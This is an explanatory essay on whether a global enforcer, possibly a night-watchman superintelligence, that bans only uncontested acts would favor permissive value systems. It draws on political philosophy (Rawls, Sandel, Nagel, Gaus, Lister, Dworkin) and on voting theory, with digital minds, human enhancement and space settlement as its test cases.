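# How leaving contested bans off a global prohibition list favors permissive value systems

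## What a short global list of bans is, and what is said to be wrong with it

A *minimal enforcer* is a global authority, human or AI, whose only mandate is to stop the acts on a fixed *prohibition list* wherever anyone attempts them. It allows everything else, although a country or town may still forbid other acts locally. No such authority exists. The idea comes from writing on how humanity might govern itself once AI systems far exceed human abilities. One system might then have the power to halt an invasion or an engineered plague anywhere on Earth, and people would have good reason to fear whoever held that power.

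Many who favor an enforcer therefore want its list to be short. In the purest version, the list holds only bans that no major value system disputes, where a major value system is any moral, religious or political outlook with a large following. The list would include a ban on releasing a lethal virus but not a ban on creating conscious machines, because people disagree about whether creating them would be a crime or a blessing. The objection is that this arrangement appears neutral but favors one side, because any disputed ban stays off the list and those who oppose it get their way.

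### From the singleton to the night watchman

The parent concept is the *singleton*, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. The concept includes a democratic world republic or a dictatorship, but also a friendly superintelligent machine or even a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers gave one another preferential treatment. All of these could solve coordination problems that a world of many independent powers may fail to solve. Bostrom's examples include arms races and a race to colonize space that would burn up resources everyone might have shared.

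One of the forms he described is a machine that people would hardly notice from day to day, a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as security. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* later developed this idea. Its name comes from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, whose night-watchman state protects people from violence and theft and does little else. The proposed artificial superintelligence (ASI) would prevent countries from invading one another, large-scale bioterrorism, and the building of any rival superintelligence strong enough to disable it. National police would still handle ordinary murders. If an army massed on a border, the ASI would first warn the government that the invasion could not succeed, then destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

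Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) applies the idea beyond the solar system. News that a neighboring galaxy had been conquered might take millions of years to arrive, so punishment after the fact would be useless, and every probe would have to carry its own enforcer. The code Forethought has in mind would require probes to respect property rights and forbid them to destroy the universe or create astronomical amounts of suffering. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, the corresponding rules for settlers forbid slavery and torture. Researchers' proposals for present-day AI, such as IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, are also brief.

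### Why its proponents want the list short

The first concern is tyranny. Bostrom observed that when a single state goes bad, other states can overtake it or intervene, its people can emigrate, and more successful societies nearby can inspire reform. None of this helps inside a bad singleton, and good enough surveillance might make such a singleton permanent. A short list limits what the enforcer is allowed to do, but it does much less to limit what the enforcer is able to do. Even Forethought's three-part code requires a machine that could overpower the whole colony it watches and audit how the colony uses its computers. Forethought accepts this, and would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the machine would enforce only the narrow code. Protection against tyranny therefore depends on both a short list and verified limits on the enforcer.

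The second reason for keeping the list short is that each added ban gives some government another reason to stay out of the agreement. *A night-watchman ASI* rests much of its case on the hope that, for some version of the mandate, no powerful country would try to prevent the system from existing. Its model is the U.S. Constitution, whose framers disagreed bitterly over the slave trade and the representation of the states but still struck a bargain, because every state wanted a union more than it wanted to win each quarrel.

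People may also change their minds about a ban. Past generations enforced bans that their descendants came to regard as wrong, but they could do so only while someone still believed in them. AI could remove that limit. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes how digital error correction would let AI systems preserve a goal, such as a ban on certain weapons, with almost no drift. A mistaken ban might then outlast everyone who ever agreed with it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* therefore recommends making new global arrangements explicitly temporary and delaying decisions about who governs space.

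Forethought says of its own three-part code that if the list is too minimal, rogue actors will find ways around the letter of it. Supporters of a short list often trust other institutions to deal with the rest. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) offers a historical case for this trust, arguing that Marx saw real dangers in early industrial capitalism and predicted a crisis, but that property rights, free contract and democratic government steered the industrial countries away from the worst outcomes. But those institutions worked inside states that could pass new bans whenever a majority wanted them, which a minimal enforcer could not do.

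### Who decides, and what happens when they cannot agree

Two features of the design matter most. The *admission rule* is the test a proposed ban must pass to enter the list, such as unanimity, a supermajority or a simple majority. The *default* is what applies when a ban fails that test.

Existing proposals are vague about how a ban gets onto the list. *A night-watchman ASI* would let a consensus of the world's major powers amend the system's duties. Forethought imagines that all the nightwatchmen would adopt a new prohibition if "everyone votes" for it, which could mean either that the vote must be unanimous or only that everyone has a vote. It also leaves open how people would decide. Agreement among powers also differs from agreement among value systems. *A night-watchman ASI* acknowledges that the ban on invasion might need an exception for Taiwan to bring China in. A ban that few moral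 traditions would dispute would then have an exception because one government insisted on it. Conversely, the objections of a faith with hundreds of millions of followers but no army might have no effect.

Whatever the list doesn't ban is usually permitted, but the default can be different. On space, *A night-watchman ASI* starts from "not yet". It imagines that England had signed a treaty in 1700 trading its claims in Canada for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Nobody today would honor that treaty, because the signatories didn't speak for later generations or understand what they were trading away. For the same reason, the paper argues, the system should stop a country that bought a large share of the universe early from sending out probes to settle it.

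An enforcer also changes what happens when negotiations fail. A commenter on that proposal points out that war is today the last resort in international bargaining, and that once war is banned, a great deal depends on what replaces it. This matters for disputed bans because, without an enforcer, a bloc of countries that considers a foreign project monstrous can threaten to stop it by force. If an enforcer forbids aggression but not the project, the bloc loses that threat and the enforcer protects the project from attack.

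A *contested ban* is one that at least one major value system supports and at least one rejects. People with a *restrictive outlook* want one or more contested bans to bind everyone, and people with a *permissive outlook* want few or none to. The labels describe what people would enforce on others. A monk who would never have his own mind copied onto a computer but would let his neighbors copy theirs has a permissive outlook on that question.

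### Three disputed acts

**Creating digital minds.** A *digital mind* runs on a computer, whether it is an AI or an uploaded human, and may have experiences or moral status. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that such minds could contribute immense value to the world, because they could need few resources, be quick to copy, and be capable of far more happiness than a human brain. If the energy one person needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, they say, it would support 120 months of life instead of one, and when energy was scarce there would be a powerful argument for giving it to the digital minds. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* focuses instead on the danger of suffering and rights violations on an enormous scale, and argues for preventing the creation of such minds until certain conditions hold. One candidate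 condition is that researchers can reliably monitor whether a digital mind is faring well or badly.

**Enhancing humans.** The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), which the Vatican published with the authorization of Pope Leo XIV, calls the transhumanist quest for immortality through technology a presumption "both naive and arrogant". It holds that no "substitution or suppression of the human" can resolve the tensions of human life. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) asks people to accept human limitations as natural and positive. Outside the Church, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories range from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon, warns of a fringe that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself". Shulman and Bostrom, by contrast, expect advanced technology to make a much better balance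 of pleasure and pain possible for humans too. They think enhanced people could share in some of the goods open to digital minds, but caution that radical changes might destroy personal identity or other things people value in being human.

**Settling space.** Writers on the enforcer mostly disagree about who may settle space, when, and under whose supervision. Forethought expects settlement by colonies that answer to nobody to lead to catastrophe. A single rogue colony might trigger a physical process that destroyed everything within its reach, or might create far more suffering than factory farming does. If each settled star system had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing such a disaster, a billion galaxies with a million settled systems each would produce about a million disasters. The rival view, which Forethought calls a utopian vision of libertarian diversity, welcomes the spread of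 countless self-governing societies as a good in itself, and some of its supporters think leaving the universe empty would be the greater loss. *AI 2040* takes a position between the two. It would distribute claims to space resources widely and let the owners sell them, subject to its few universal rules.

These texts do not match the definitions exactly. The Commission's verdict on transhumanism is a moral judgment, and in that passage the Commission does not ask any authority to outlaw anything. Someone can think enhancement is a grave error and still prefer persuasion to force. People with a restrictive outlook, in the sense that matters for the list, also want the ban to bind those who reject the reasons for it.

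### The objection, step by step

With these terms in place, the objection runs as follows.

1. The admission rule lets in only those bans that no major value system disputes.
2. At least one major value system disputes the ban on a given act, for instance creating digital minds. The ban therefore fails.
3. When a ban fails, the default applies, and the default is permission.
4. Permission is what the permissive outlook wanted and what the restrictive outlook opposed.

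It follows that the permissive outlook gets its rule on every contested ban, and that it does so without having to persuade anybody.

The first two steps only apply the definitions. The third describes a decision the designers could have made differently, as the "not yet" on early claims to space shows. *AI 2040* has already drawn a closely related complaint. Because its claims to space resources can be bought and sold, people who are rich when superintelligence arrives could end up owning most of the galaxies, perhaps forever. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* replies that "tradability is a design choice, not a law of nature", and suggests that nobody should be able to sell a share. That complaint is about wealth, but in both cases a background rule that seems to leave everyone free settles the outcome in favor of one group.

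The fourth step fits the definitions better than it fits real people, as the case of digital minds shows. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) call for a "considerate and welcoming approach" to digital minds, so they are far from wanting a ban. But they also hold that society must regulate AI reproduction, so that firms and states do not create minds whose lives would not be good enough, and that it must be able to govern what happens inside privately owned computers. A list with nothing on it about digital minds would disappoint them badly. They might still prefer such a list to a flat ban, though they want neither. Leaving the subject out entirely satisfies only people who want no rules on it, and they may be few. Forethought's clause against astronomical suffering would remove part of the difficulty, since it would cover the worst cases.

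The four steps establish the *weak claim* that when the only options are a universal ban and silence, the party that opposes the ban gets the rule it prefers. Many people who press the objection have in mind the *strong claim* that the permissive party's values will come to dominate the world. The strong claim does not follow from the four steps, because it depends on what people would do with their freedom and on whether those who use it most would outgrow or outbid everybody else.

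There are reasons to think a short list of bans could favor permissive value systems. Shulman and Bostrom note that software is easy to copy, so digital minds could outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. They add that one-person-one-vote democracy could not continue unchanged if someone could mass-produce minds that reliably supported a cause. A community that refused to create such minds would keep its way of life for a while but lose its share of the vote. In space, a free-for-all would reward whoever claimed the most resources soonest, and people who thought the stars should be left alone could protect them only by joining the race to claim them.

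But the people who argued for freedom might not win such a contest. Bostrom and Shulman expect that unregulated evolutionary dynamics would override the values of existing governments and electorates in favor of whatever reproduces best in the very short run. Forethought fears the spread of value systems it calls "locust", which aim only at acquisition and consumption. Either outcome would be as complete a defeat for the philosopher who hoped for a thousand flourishing societies as for the theologian.

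Commenters on the announcement of *AI 2040* raised a further complication. One objected to handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics, and called laws such as "no slavery, no torture" "nowhere near sufficient" to make it safe. Another answered that agreeing to live and let live had worked better than most other settlements of religious conflict, and that dogmatic settlers were unlikely to keep the same dogma for more than a few hundred or a few thousand years. A skeptic then asked what would happen once believers could tell a capable AI to keep them faithful. In this argument, religious traditionalists stand to gain from the permissive rule, because they could use the freedom that the enforcer guarantees to build societies that forbid almost everything. The rule could then produce a universe with very few permissive values in it.

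### Three meanings of "neutral"

Whether the short list is neutral depends on which of three things the word means.

A rule has *neutrality of justification* if people can defend it without assuming that any disputed value system is true or false. A ban on engineered plagues meets this standard because Catholics, Confucians and utilitarians can all accept it to protect their own lives.

*Procedural neutrality* means that a decision rule treats "ban" and "no ban" alike, so neither needs more support than the other. A simple majority vote between the two comes close, since either side wins with just over half the votes.

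*Neutrality of effect* means that a rule leaves rival value systems equally able to get what they want. Giving half the reachable galaxies to people who would fill them and half to people who would leave them untouched would be closer to neutral in this sense than letting the two groups race to claim them.

The main argument for leaving contested bans off the list is that no one should have to live under a ban supported only by a creed they reject. The weak claim is that requiring unanimity favors a ban's opponents, because a single major objector can keep the ban off the list while its supporters need everyone to agree. This imbalance exists even if unanimity was adopted for impartial reasons. The strong claim is that the imbalance would let permissive values crowd out the others. A defender of unanimity could accept the weak claim and still deny the strong one, which only evidence about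 how people and societies behave without a ban could settle.

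## Philosophical arguments over whether silence is neutral

Political philosophers were debating a domestic version of this objection long before anyone proposed a global enforcer. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens who disagree about religion and the good life should set aside, or "bracket", the question of whose doctrine is true and base the main rules of their society on reasons all of them can accept. If a state brackets a dispute and therefore passes no law about it, it lets one side do what the other considers a grave wrong. Rawls's critics asked how the state could justify that without taking sides.

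### Sandel on abortion and slavery

In his 1994 review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, published under the same title, the political philosopher Michael Sandel used abortion as a test case. Suppose a liberal wants to keep abortion legal for the sake of toleration and women's equality, and says the state should take no position on when human life begins. If the Catholic Church is right that a fetus has the same moral status as a child, then abortion is morally equivalent to murder, and the law permits about 1.5 million killings a year, by Sandel's figure. Toleration and equality matter a great deal, but it is hard to see how they could outweigh that. A liberal who thinks they settle the matter must already believe that the Church is mistaken, which is a position on the question she said the state should leave open.

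Sandel supports abortion rights and thinks people can show a relevant moral difference between aborting an early fetus and killing a child. He criticizes liberals for claiming that they don't need to show this difference.

His reasoning also assumes that abortion would be wrongful killing if the fetus were a person. Judith Jarvis Thomson had challenged this assumption in 1971 by imagining someone who wakes up connected to a famous violinist who needs their kidneys to survive. She argued that the violinist's right to life gives him no right to use another person's body. If she is right, people can defend abortion without settling whether a fetus is a person, although opponents may reject her assumptions about what a mother owes her child.

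Sandel's other case is the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas wanted the national government to stay neutral on slavery and let the people of each western territory decide whether to allow it. He said that Americans would never agree about slavery and that federal intervention on either side risked civil war. He claimed not to care which way the territories voted. Lincoln was not an abolitionist, but he wanted to keep slavery out of the territories. He answered that only someone who saw nothing wrong with slavery could take Douglas's position, since "no man can logically say he don't care whether a wrong is voted up".

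A minimal enforcer whose list doesn't mention digital minds would be in Douglas's position. Each country could ban or allow them, and the enforcer wouldn't intervene either way.

A follower of Rawls can say that slavery violates the ideal of free and equal citizenship on which American public life rests. Sandel grants that this argument works today, after the Civil War and the civil rights movement, but it would not have worked well in 1858. The Constitution counted three-fifths of the slave population when apportioning seats in Congress and required the return of fugitive slaves, and the Supreme Court had just ruled that African Americans were not citizens. Anyone relying only on the shared political ideas of the time would have struggled to explain why Lincoln was right. Shared ideas about the standing of digital minds are even less developed now than ideas about racial equality were then,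 so an appeal to them would be weak.

### What Nagel and Rawls can answer

Thomas Nagel, a philosopher who defends Rawls, replied in The New York Review of Books in May 2006. He wrote that a liberal state should be neutral only about questions it can leave to private choice, such as religious observance. People have to decide together about taxes, military spending and the environment. Slavery was part of the law of property and affected how many seats each state had in Congress. Neither its defenders nor its opponents regarded it as a matter of private morality, so a liberal had no reason to side with Douglas.

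This reply helps Rawls more than it helps supporters of a short list. Property law would also determine whether anyone can own a digital mind. Political representation would be affected too, because someone could mass-produce minds that voted for a cause, as Shulman and Bostrom warn. The status of digital minds is a question that people have to answer collectively under Nagel's test. Each country could answer it separately, but Douglas proposed the same approach to slavery.

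Nagel accused Sandel of begging the question on abortion, and the two continued the argument that October. In his letter, Sandel wrote that liberals cannot defend a right to abortion "without implicitly denying that the fetus is a person". Nagel replied that he was not neutral about the fetus either, but he thought there was an additional reason against outlawing abortion that does not depend on what a fetus is. Respect for fellow citizens, he argued, counts against using state power to impose a personal or religious value on people who reject it. A devout Catholic could accept this reason, and some Catholics do defend the legal right while believing abortion is wrong.

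Nagel then conceded that equal respect is only one value, and that it may not persuade somebody who is convinced that abortion is as bad as killing a child. He wrote that the liberal argument would fail with that person.

Sandel therefore overstated his case, since there is a neutral reason for permission. But Nagel's concession leaves the more important part of Sandel's argument intact. Whether the neutral reason is strong enough depends on how bad the permitted act is, and people cannot judge that without addressing the question they disagree about. The same holds for a list that omits digital minds. Its defenders can say, without taking sides, that no one should impose a contested morality on the whole world, but they have to take a side to claim that this reason outweighs whatever might happen to the minds.

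Rawls answered a different complaint, that liberal institutions favor some ways of life over others. He held that a just state must not design its institutions to promote any one doctrine, but he considered neutrality of effect impracticable, because any set of institutions helps some doctrines win followers and makes others harder to sustain. A strict religious community, for example, may lose its young people in a society that guarantees freedom of conscience. Rawls thought one could regret that loss without considering it an injustice.

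If Rawls is right, the strong claim that permissive values would come to dominate the world is not by itself an objection to the list. People whose way of life declined because others freely preferred something else would have no grievance against the enforcer. But Rawls's reply covers only doctrines that decline under institutions that are already just. It does not address the people Sandel's argument is about, those whom other people's freedom might injure.

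### Disputes over who counts

The principle that a state should treat all persons as free and equal does not specify who is a person. Laborde (2018), in *Abortion, Marriage and Cognate Problems*, accepts that neutral political values cannot settle the moral standing of fetuses or animals, because people need to know whose freedom and equality are at stake before they can apply those values. She draws on the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer, who examined attempts by Rawls, Nagel and others to defend abortion rights on neutral grounds and concluded that all failed.

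Kramer's objections apply to digital minds with little change. Some liberals dismiss opponents of abortion as unreasonable because their views come from religion. But philosophers such as John Finnis argue from the biological continuity between embryo and adult, and there are also secular arguments that a machine could suffer. To liberals who appeal to toleration, Kramer replies that a person who reasonably believes an act is murder has good reason not to tolerate it. Other liberals propose a compromise between the right to life and women's equality, yet nobody would compromise on protecting an acknowledged person from murder.

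In one respect, leaving moral status unsettled is harder to defend for digital minds than for fetuses. Thomson's argument allowed defenders of abortion to leave the status of the fetus open because a pregnant woman's own body is at stake. A developer's body is not at stake in creating a digital mind, so if such minds can suffer, a company that creates a million miserable ones cannot appeal to self-defense or bodily autonomy.

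But the comparison with abortion also fails in a way that weakens the case for restriction. If a fetus is a person, that is a strong reason to forbid abortion, whereas the personhood of a digital mind would be a strong reason to forbid torturing or enslaving it, but not obviously a reason to forbid creating it. Shulman and Bostrom take the interests of digital minds very seriously and, partly for that reason, want the world to welcome them. Sandel's argument shows that silence about digital minds is not neutral, but not that a flat ban would be better.

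Kramer suggests that if the Catholic view of the fetus is false, holding it becomes unreasonable, and a law that ignores it can still be neutral among all reasonable views. Laborde doubts that philosophers can meet the standard this requires, which is to show that a fetus is not a person as conclusively as we now know that a slave is one. No one is close to showing that conclusively whether digital minds are persons.

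Human enhancement is different because everyone agrees that an adult who wants to alter his own body is a person. The alteration mainly affects him, and he consents to it. A theologian who considers the alteration a grave error can accept Nagel's reason for leaving him alone, just as she accepts that her neighbors worship other gods or none.

Parents who edit an embryo's genes, however, are choosing for someone else. And Laborde finds a similar difficulty in disputes where no one's personhood is in doubt. A conservative Catholic can agree that gay and straight citizens are equals and still oppose same-sex marriage, because he defines marriage differently. The principle of equality cannot settle the dispute until both sides agree on what marriage is. An opponent of enhancement could likewise agree that people are free to improve their health but deny that a change to human nature is an improvement.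 So silence about enhancement is not perfectly neutral either, but its defenders run much less risk of permitting a killing.

### Who has to prove what

Nagel's reason for restraint presupposes that people who want to use force must justify it to those they would force. Rawls assumed that free people will always disagree about the good life but can broadly agree about justice. Sandel doubted that they can agree about justice, pointing to disputes over affirmative action, taxes, immigration and capital punishment. If disagreement is enough to stop a state from promoting one view of the good life, it should also be enough to stop it from enforcing one view of justice, which might leave hardly any laws.

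Gerald Gaus (2010), in *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, accepted a moderate version of this result. He held that coercive laws must be justified to every member of the public, which happens when each member has sufficient reason to endorse them. These reasons can differ, so a Buddhist and a utilitarian might endorse the same law for reasons that carry no weight with the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* explains, most theorists also idealize the members by asking what they would endorse if they had better information and reasoned well, so that nobody can block a law out of spite or ignorance.

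This principle sets the condition a law must meet to be justified, but not what should happen when a law fails to meet it. Many of its defenders therefore add a *liberty principle*, which presumes that people may do as they like until someone justifies stopping them. Together the two principles support the short list, where a ban is added only by unanimous agreement and anything unlisted is permitted by default (international law has long had a similar default for states). But a person can accept the first principle without the second.

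Gaus concluded that public justification is compatible with many forms of liberalism, including egalitarian ones, but that overall it "tilts" toward classical liberalism, with its smaller state. He did not regard this as a defect, because he thought that if respecting people as free and equal leads to fewer laws, then respect requires fewer laws. A supporter of the short list could defend its tilt toward permissive outlooks in the same way.

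Gaus also had a way to keep disagreement over details from blocking every law. In his example, Alf, Betty, Charlie and Doris consider four possible laws on one subject. All of them think laws A and B are better than no law. Betty and Doris think C is worse than no law, and Alf thinks the same of D. A and B are therefore *eligible*, and the group may choose between them by vote or some other reasonable procedure, even though its members disagree about which is better.

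Andrew Lister (2011), in *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?*, argues that philosophers have conflated two different requirements. Under the *coercion version*, which Gaus adopted, every reasonable person must be able to accept the law itself, and if someone cannot, the state does not act. Under the *reasons version*, which Lister prefers, every reasonable person must be able to accept the reasons on which the state decides. The state excludes any reason that fails this test and decides on the rest, even if people weigh them differently. Under this version, inaction has no special standing, because a decision to leave a practice alone needs acceptable reasons as much as a decision to forbid it.

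### One ban under both versions

Suppose someone proposes that the enforcer stop anyone from creating digital minds that can suffer. Supporters think developers could not make such minds without making many that live in torment. An engineer expects most such minds to be happy and would rather have no ban.

Under the coercion version, the ban fails as long as her view is reasonable, no matter how many people support the ban or how terrible they think the alternative is. Creating such minds is then legal wherever local law permits it.

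The result changes if the ban is part of a larger one, as Lister shows with abortion. A ban on abortion alone fails the test, since some reasonable people prefer no ban. But one could also treat abortion as a question about the law of murder, with three options: a broad law that covers some abortions, a narrow law that covers none, and no law against murder. Every reasonable person prefers either law to no law, so both are eligible and a majority may choose the broad one. The enforcer's designers could likewise offer a broad ban on mass torture that includes creating digital minds that can suffer, a narrow ban that protects only humans, and no ban on mass torture. The engineer would accept even the broad ban rather than leave torturers free to act, so she would no longer have a veto.

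The default therefore depends on how people divide up the choices, as Lister (2010) had already argued in *Public justification and the limits of state action*. One way to prevent such bundling is to require unanimous support for each additional bit of coercion. The broad ban would then have to be acceptable compared with both the narrow ban and no ban, and the engineer would get her veto back. But Lister points out that the more finely people measure coercion, the closer the most libertarian reasonable citizen comes to being a dictator.

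Gaus rejected that requirement. Lister thinks Gaus must then split policies into the smallest parts that people can judge separately, because otherwise a contested ban could always enter the law as part of a popular package. But some policies cannot be split this way. Gaus would consider two issues separately only when all reasonable people regard them as independent.

That condition matters a great deal for a global list. A bloc of countries that abhors digital minds, for example, would give up the right to invade others only if the enforcer also banned such minds, because force is its last means of stopping them. A rival bloc wants protection from invasion, but not if it must give up its research. The two blocs rank the possible lists as follows.

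| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive bloc | Both bans | No list | Ban on invasion only |
| Permissive bloc | Ban on invasion only | No list | Both bans |

If neither the list with the contested ban nor the list without it is better for both blocs than having no list, the coercion version of the argument rules out both, and the permissive bloc loses the protection it wanted. Leaving the ban off by default therefore benefits the permissive bloc only if the restrictive bloc wants the other bans enough to accept a list without it.

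Under the reasons version, people first set aside arguments that many reasonable people cannot accept, such as the claims that only God may create minds and that humanity has a destiny to fill the universe with them. They keep the principle that nobody should inflict severe suffering on a being that can feel it, and the engineer's point that a ban would prevent many good lives. Participants would weigh these reasons differently and settle the matter by a vote or another fair procedure, so neither side would win automatically. The dispute over who counts would return, though, as soon as someone asked whether a digital mind can feel anything.

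The reasons version has disadvantages for anyone who fears a powerful enforcer, because somebody has to rule on which reasons are acceptable, and a majority can impose a ban on people who think the shared reasons count against it. In a later book, Lister defends the reasons version as a form of civic friendship, a valuable relationship among citizens who leave their private doctrines out of joint decisions. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the coercion version would serve this friendship better, because religious citizens feel alienated from politics when they may not appeal to the reasons that move them most. The reviewer also asks how people can achieve friendship with someone by forcing her to obey a law she rejects even on common grounds. It is also doubtful that people on different continents, let alone in different galaxies, are civic friends.

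### Coercion where there is no ban

James Boettcher (2017), in *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification*, challenges the assumption that a state coerces people only when it acts. If a state has no laws on inheritance, employment or health care, workers without property may have to accept whatever terms employers offer, which Marxists call structural coercion. Boettcher's argument does not depend on the Marxist theory being true, because the form of public justification he criticizes lets a citizen defeat a law with any reason that others find intelligible, even if they do not share it. Since libertarians can defeat any property system that restrains employers and Marxists can defeat any that does not, no system can be justified, although a society has to have one.

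A list without a ban on enhancement might produce similar pressure. If most surgeons took a drug that let them operate for 20 hours without a break, the rest might have to take it or find other work. Whether this is coercion is debatable, since nobody threatens them.

Digital minds are a clearer example, because whether silence about owning them avoids coercion depends on whether they have a will. An enforcer that forbids invasion but not such ownership would defend a country where companies own digital minds, and would use force against anyone who invaded to free them. Boettcher defines coercion as a powerful agent's use of enforceable constraints to determine the will of another. If a digital mind has a will, its owner's control over it fits that definition, and the enforcer helps maintain it. If not, the enforcer is only protecting property.

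Boettcher's own proposal is close to Lister's. He would require reasons acceptable to all reasonable people for any decision about a society's basic institutions, whether or not it directly forces anyone to do anything. He singles out these institutions because people cannot easily leave them, they rest on force, and no higher authority can hear an appeal against them. All of this would be true of a global enforcer, so under his proposal its designers would owe everyone a justification for the default as well as for each ban.

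### The anarchist's veto

Requiring unanimity may rule out even the bans that supporters of a short list want to keep. Philip Shadd (2016), in *Why Nothing Is Justified by Justificatory Liberalism*, imagines an objector modeled on Mikhail Bakunin, the 19th-century Russian anarchist. In Rawls's theory, reasonable people are willing to cooperate with others on fair terms and accept that free people will go on disagreeing about fundamental questions. The anarchist meets both conditions, because he regards everyone as free and equal and wants a federation of voluntary communes in which many ways of life can flourish. But he believes that any central power will end up in the hands of a small group of officials and experts, so he rejects the state and every law it would enforce. His objection means that no law is legitimate if laws need the agreement of all reasonable people.

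An enforcer more powerful than any army would alarm him even more than a state does. He would object to it even if its only task were to stop engineered plagues. He can do so without defending plagues, because he objects to the enforcer's existence.

A philosopher could define "reasonable" more narrowly to exclude him. Shadd replies that this would build the desired conclusion into the definition and leave the theory with little to offer societies as divided as real ones. It would also weaken the theory's claim to impartiality between rival doctrines. Other defenders of public justification answer that people need shared rules enough to have reason to accept imperfect ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both Rawls and Gaus also argued that shared ideas and practices make a complete deadlock unlikely. But Rawls admitted that some societies may have no basic institutions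 that all their members could accept. The world as a whole is more likely than any single country to be in that situation.

The short list avoids an anarchist veto by counting only *major* value systems. For Shadd, it doesn't matter whether anyone actually holds the anarchist's view, but the admission rule gives no veto to a doctrine with few followers. This makes a list possible but weakens the argument for unanimity, which was that nobody should live under a rule they have good reason to reject, however few they are. If designers may override a small minority to ban plagues, they need a new argument for why they may not override a large minority to ban something else. They could point to the danger of tyranny or the need to bring powerful countries into the agreement. Those reasons are serious but practical, and designers have to weigh them against the harm a missing ban might allow. Jacob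 Barrett and Andreas Schmidt, who base public justification on moral uncertainty, also do not make it an absolute requirement.

### Claims over acts done elsewhere

A defender of silence might say that what strangers do in another country, or on another planet, is nobody else's business. Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) offers a theoretical basis for this reply by distinguishing *personal preferences*, which concern a person's own goods and opportunities, from *external preferences*, which concern what other people should have or how they should live.

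In one of Dworkin's examples, a town must choose between building a swimming pool and a theater. Besides the swimmers, some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes or think the theater is immoral. If officials add up all these wishes, the theatergoers may lose partly because their neighbors disapprove of them. Dworkin concluded that such a count does not treat people as equals. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart disagreed because he thought that officials who count each person's wishes once, whatever those wishes are about, have not counted anyone twice.

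If Dworkin is right, the case for a worldwide ban on enhancement is much weaker. A woman who would never alter her own body loses nothing when a stranger light-years away alters his. Her wish that he not do it is an external preference, which the enforcer's designers should disregard.

Anyone who discounts preferences about other people's lives would also have to discount the hope that trillions of happy minds will one day fill the galaxies. The permissive case would then rest on the interests of those who want to create minds or settle space themselves, and perhaps on the interests of the minds they would create.

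People with restrictive views have a better claim when they object to what the enforcer does in everyone's name. Boettcher discusses Colin Bird's example of a state that uses the profits of a voluntary lottery to promote a disputed way of life. The state forces nobody to do anything, but citizens who reject that way of life can complain that the government is promoting it on their behalf. Boettcher agrees, although he thinks residents would have no such complaint if a neighborhood association did the same with the proceeds of a weekly game night. A global enforcer is far more like the state than the association, so people who find a colony abhorrent could object if the enforcer defended it in the name of humanity. This objection supports demanding that the enforcer stay out of the colony's affairs, but not that it shut the colony down.

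Dworkin's distinction does not help defenders of silence if the act has victims. A person who wants the police to stop a murder on another continent has a preference about other people's lives, but the case for stopping it rests on the victim's own preference, which is personal no matter how far away the victim is. Many who would ban digital minds say they are protecting the minds themselves. Anyone who dismisses these people as busybodies must first show that such minds have no interests or that their interests would be safe. Dworkin saw the need for such an argument when he wrote about abortion. As Laborde recounts, he argued that a fetus has no interests of its own, and he did not treat that question as one the law could leave open.

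## Voting and competition models of what happens without a ban

The weak claim is about a voting rule, so it can be settled with a short proof. The strong claim is a prediction about which values would spread if the enforcer stayed out of a dispute. Testing it requires a model of how communities act, grow and vote, and every such model rests on assumptions that may be false.

### What majority rule has and unanimity lacks

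In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, May (1952) proved that when a group chooses between two options, only simple majority rule meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes these conditions.

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- *Anonymity*: the result depends on how many people vote each way, not on who they are.
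- *Neutrality*: if all voters switch sides, the result switches too.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if an option is tied or ahead and some voters move toward it while the rest stay put, that option wins.

Neutrality in May's sense is the same as procedural neutrality. Hansen (2009) goes through the proof in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, lecture slides named after May's paper. Suppose five people vote for a ban and five against, and the rule produces a ban. If all ten switch sides, neutrality requires the opposite result. But the count is still five to five, and under anonymity only the count matters, so the result must also stay the same. An even split must therefore produce a tie. Under positive responsiveness, one extra vote for the ban breaks the tie in its favor, and further votes for it cannot undo this. By neutrality, the same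 holds for votes against.

Requiring unanimity for a ban fails the neutrality test. If nine people out of ten want a ban and one doesn't, there is no ban. If all ten switch sides, neutrality requires the outcome to switch too, but there is still no ban. Lower supermajority thresholds have the same defect. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* gives the example of a legislature that needs three-fifths of the votes to approve new spending. A majority that opposes the spending can always block it, but a majority that favors it may fall short of three-fifths.

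Hansen also describes a neutral version of unanimity, which requires every vote for either option and otherwise leaves the matter undecided. This version violates positive responsiveness instead, because changing a single vote usually doesn't end a deadlock. It would not help the designers of a global list, because when a company switches on a digital mind, the enforcer either stops it or doesn't, so in practice a deadlock means permission.

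The admission rule for a short list also violates anonymity if the voters are people rather than value systems. A faith with two billion followers and a movement with a hundred million each have one veto, while a sect with ten thousand has none.

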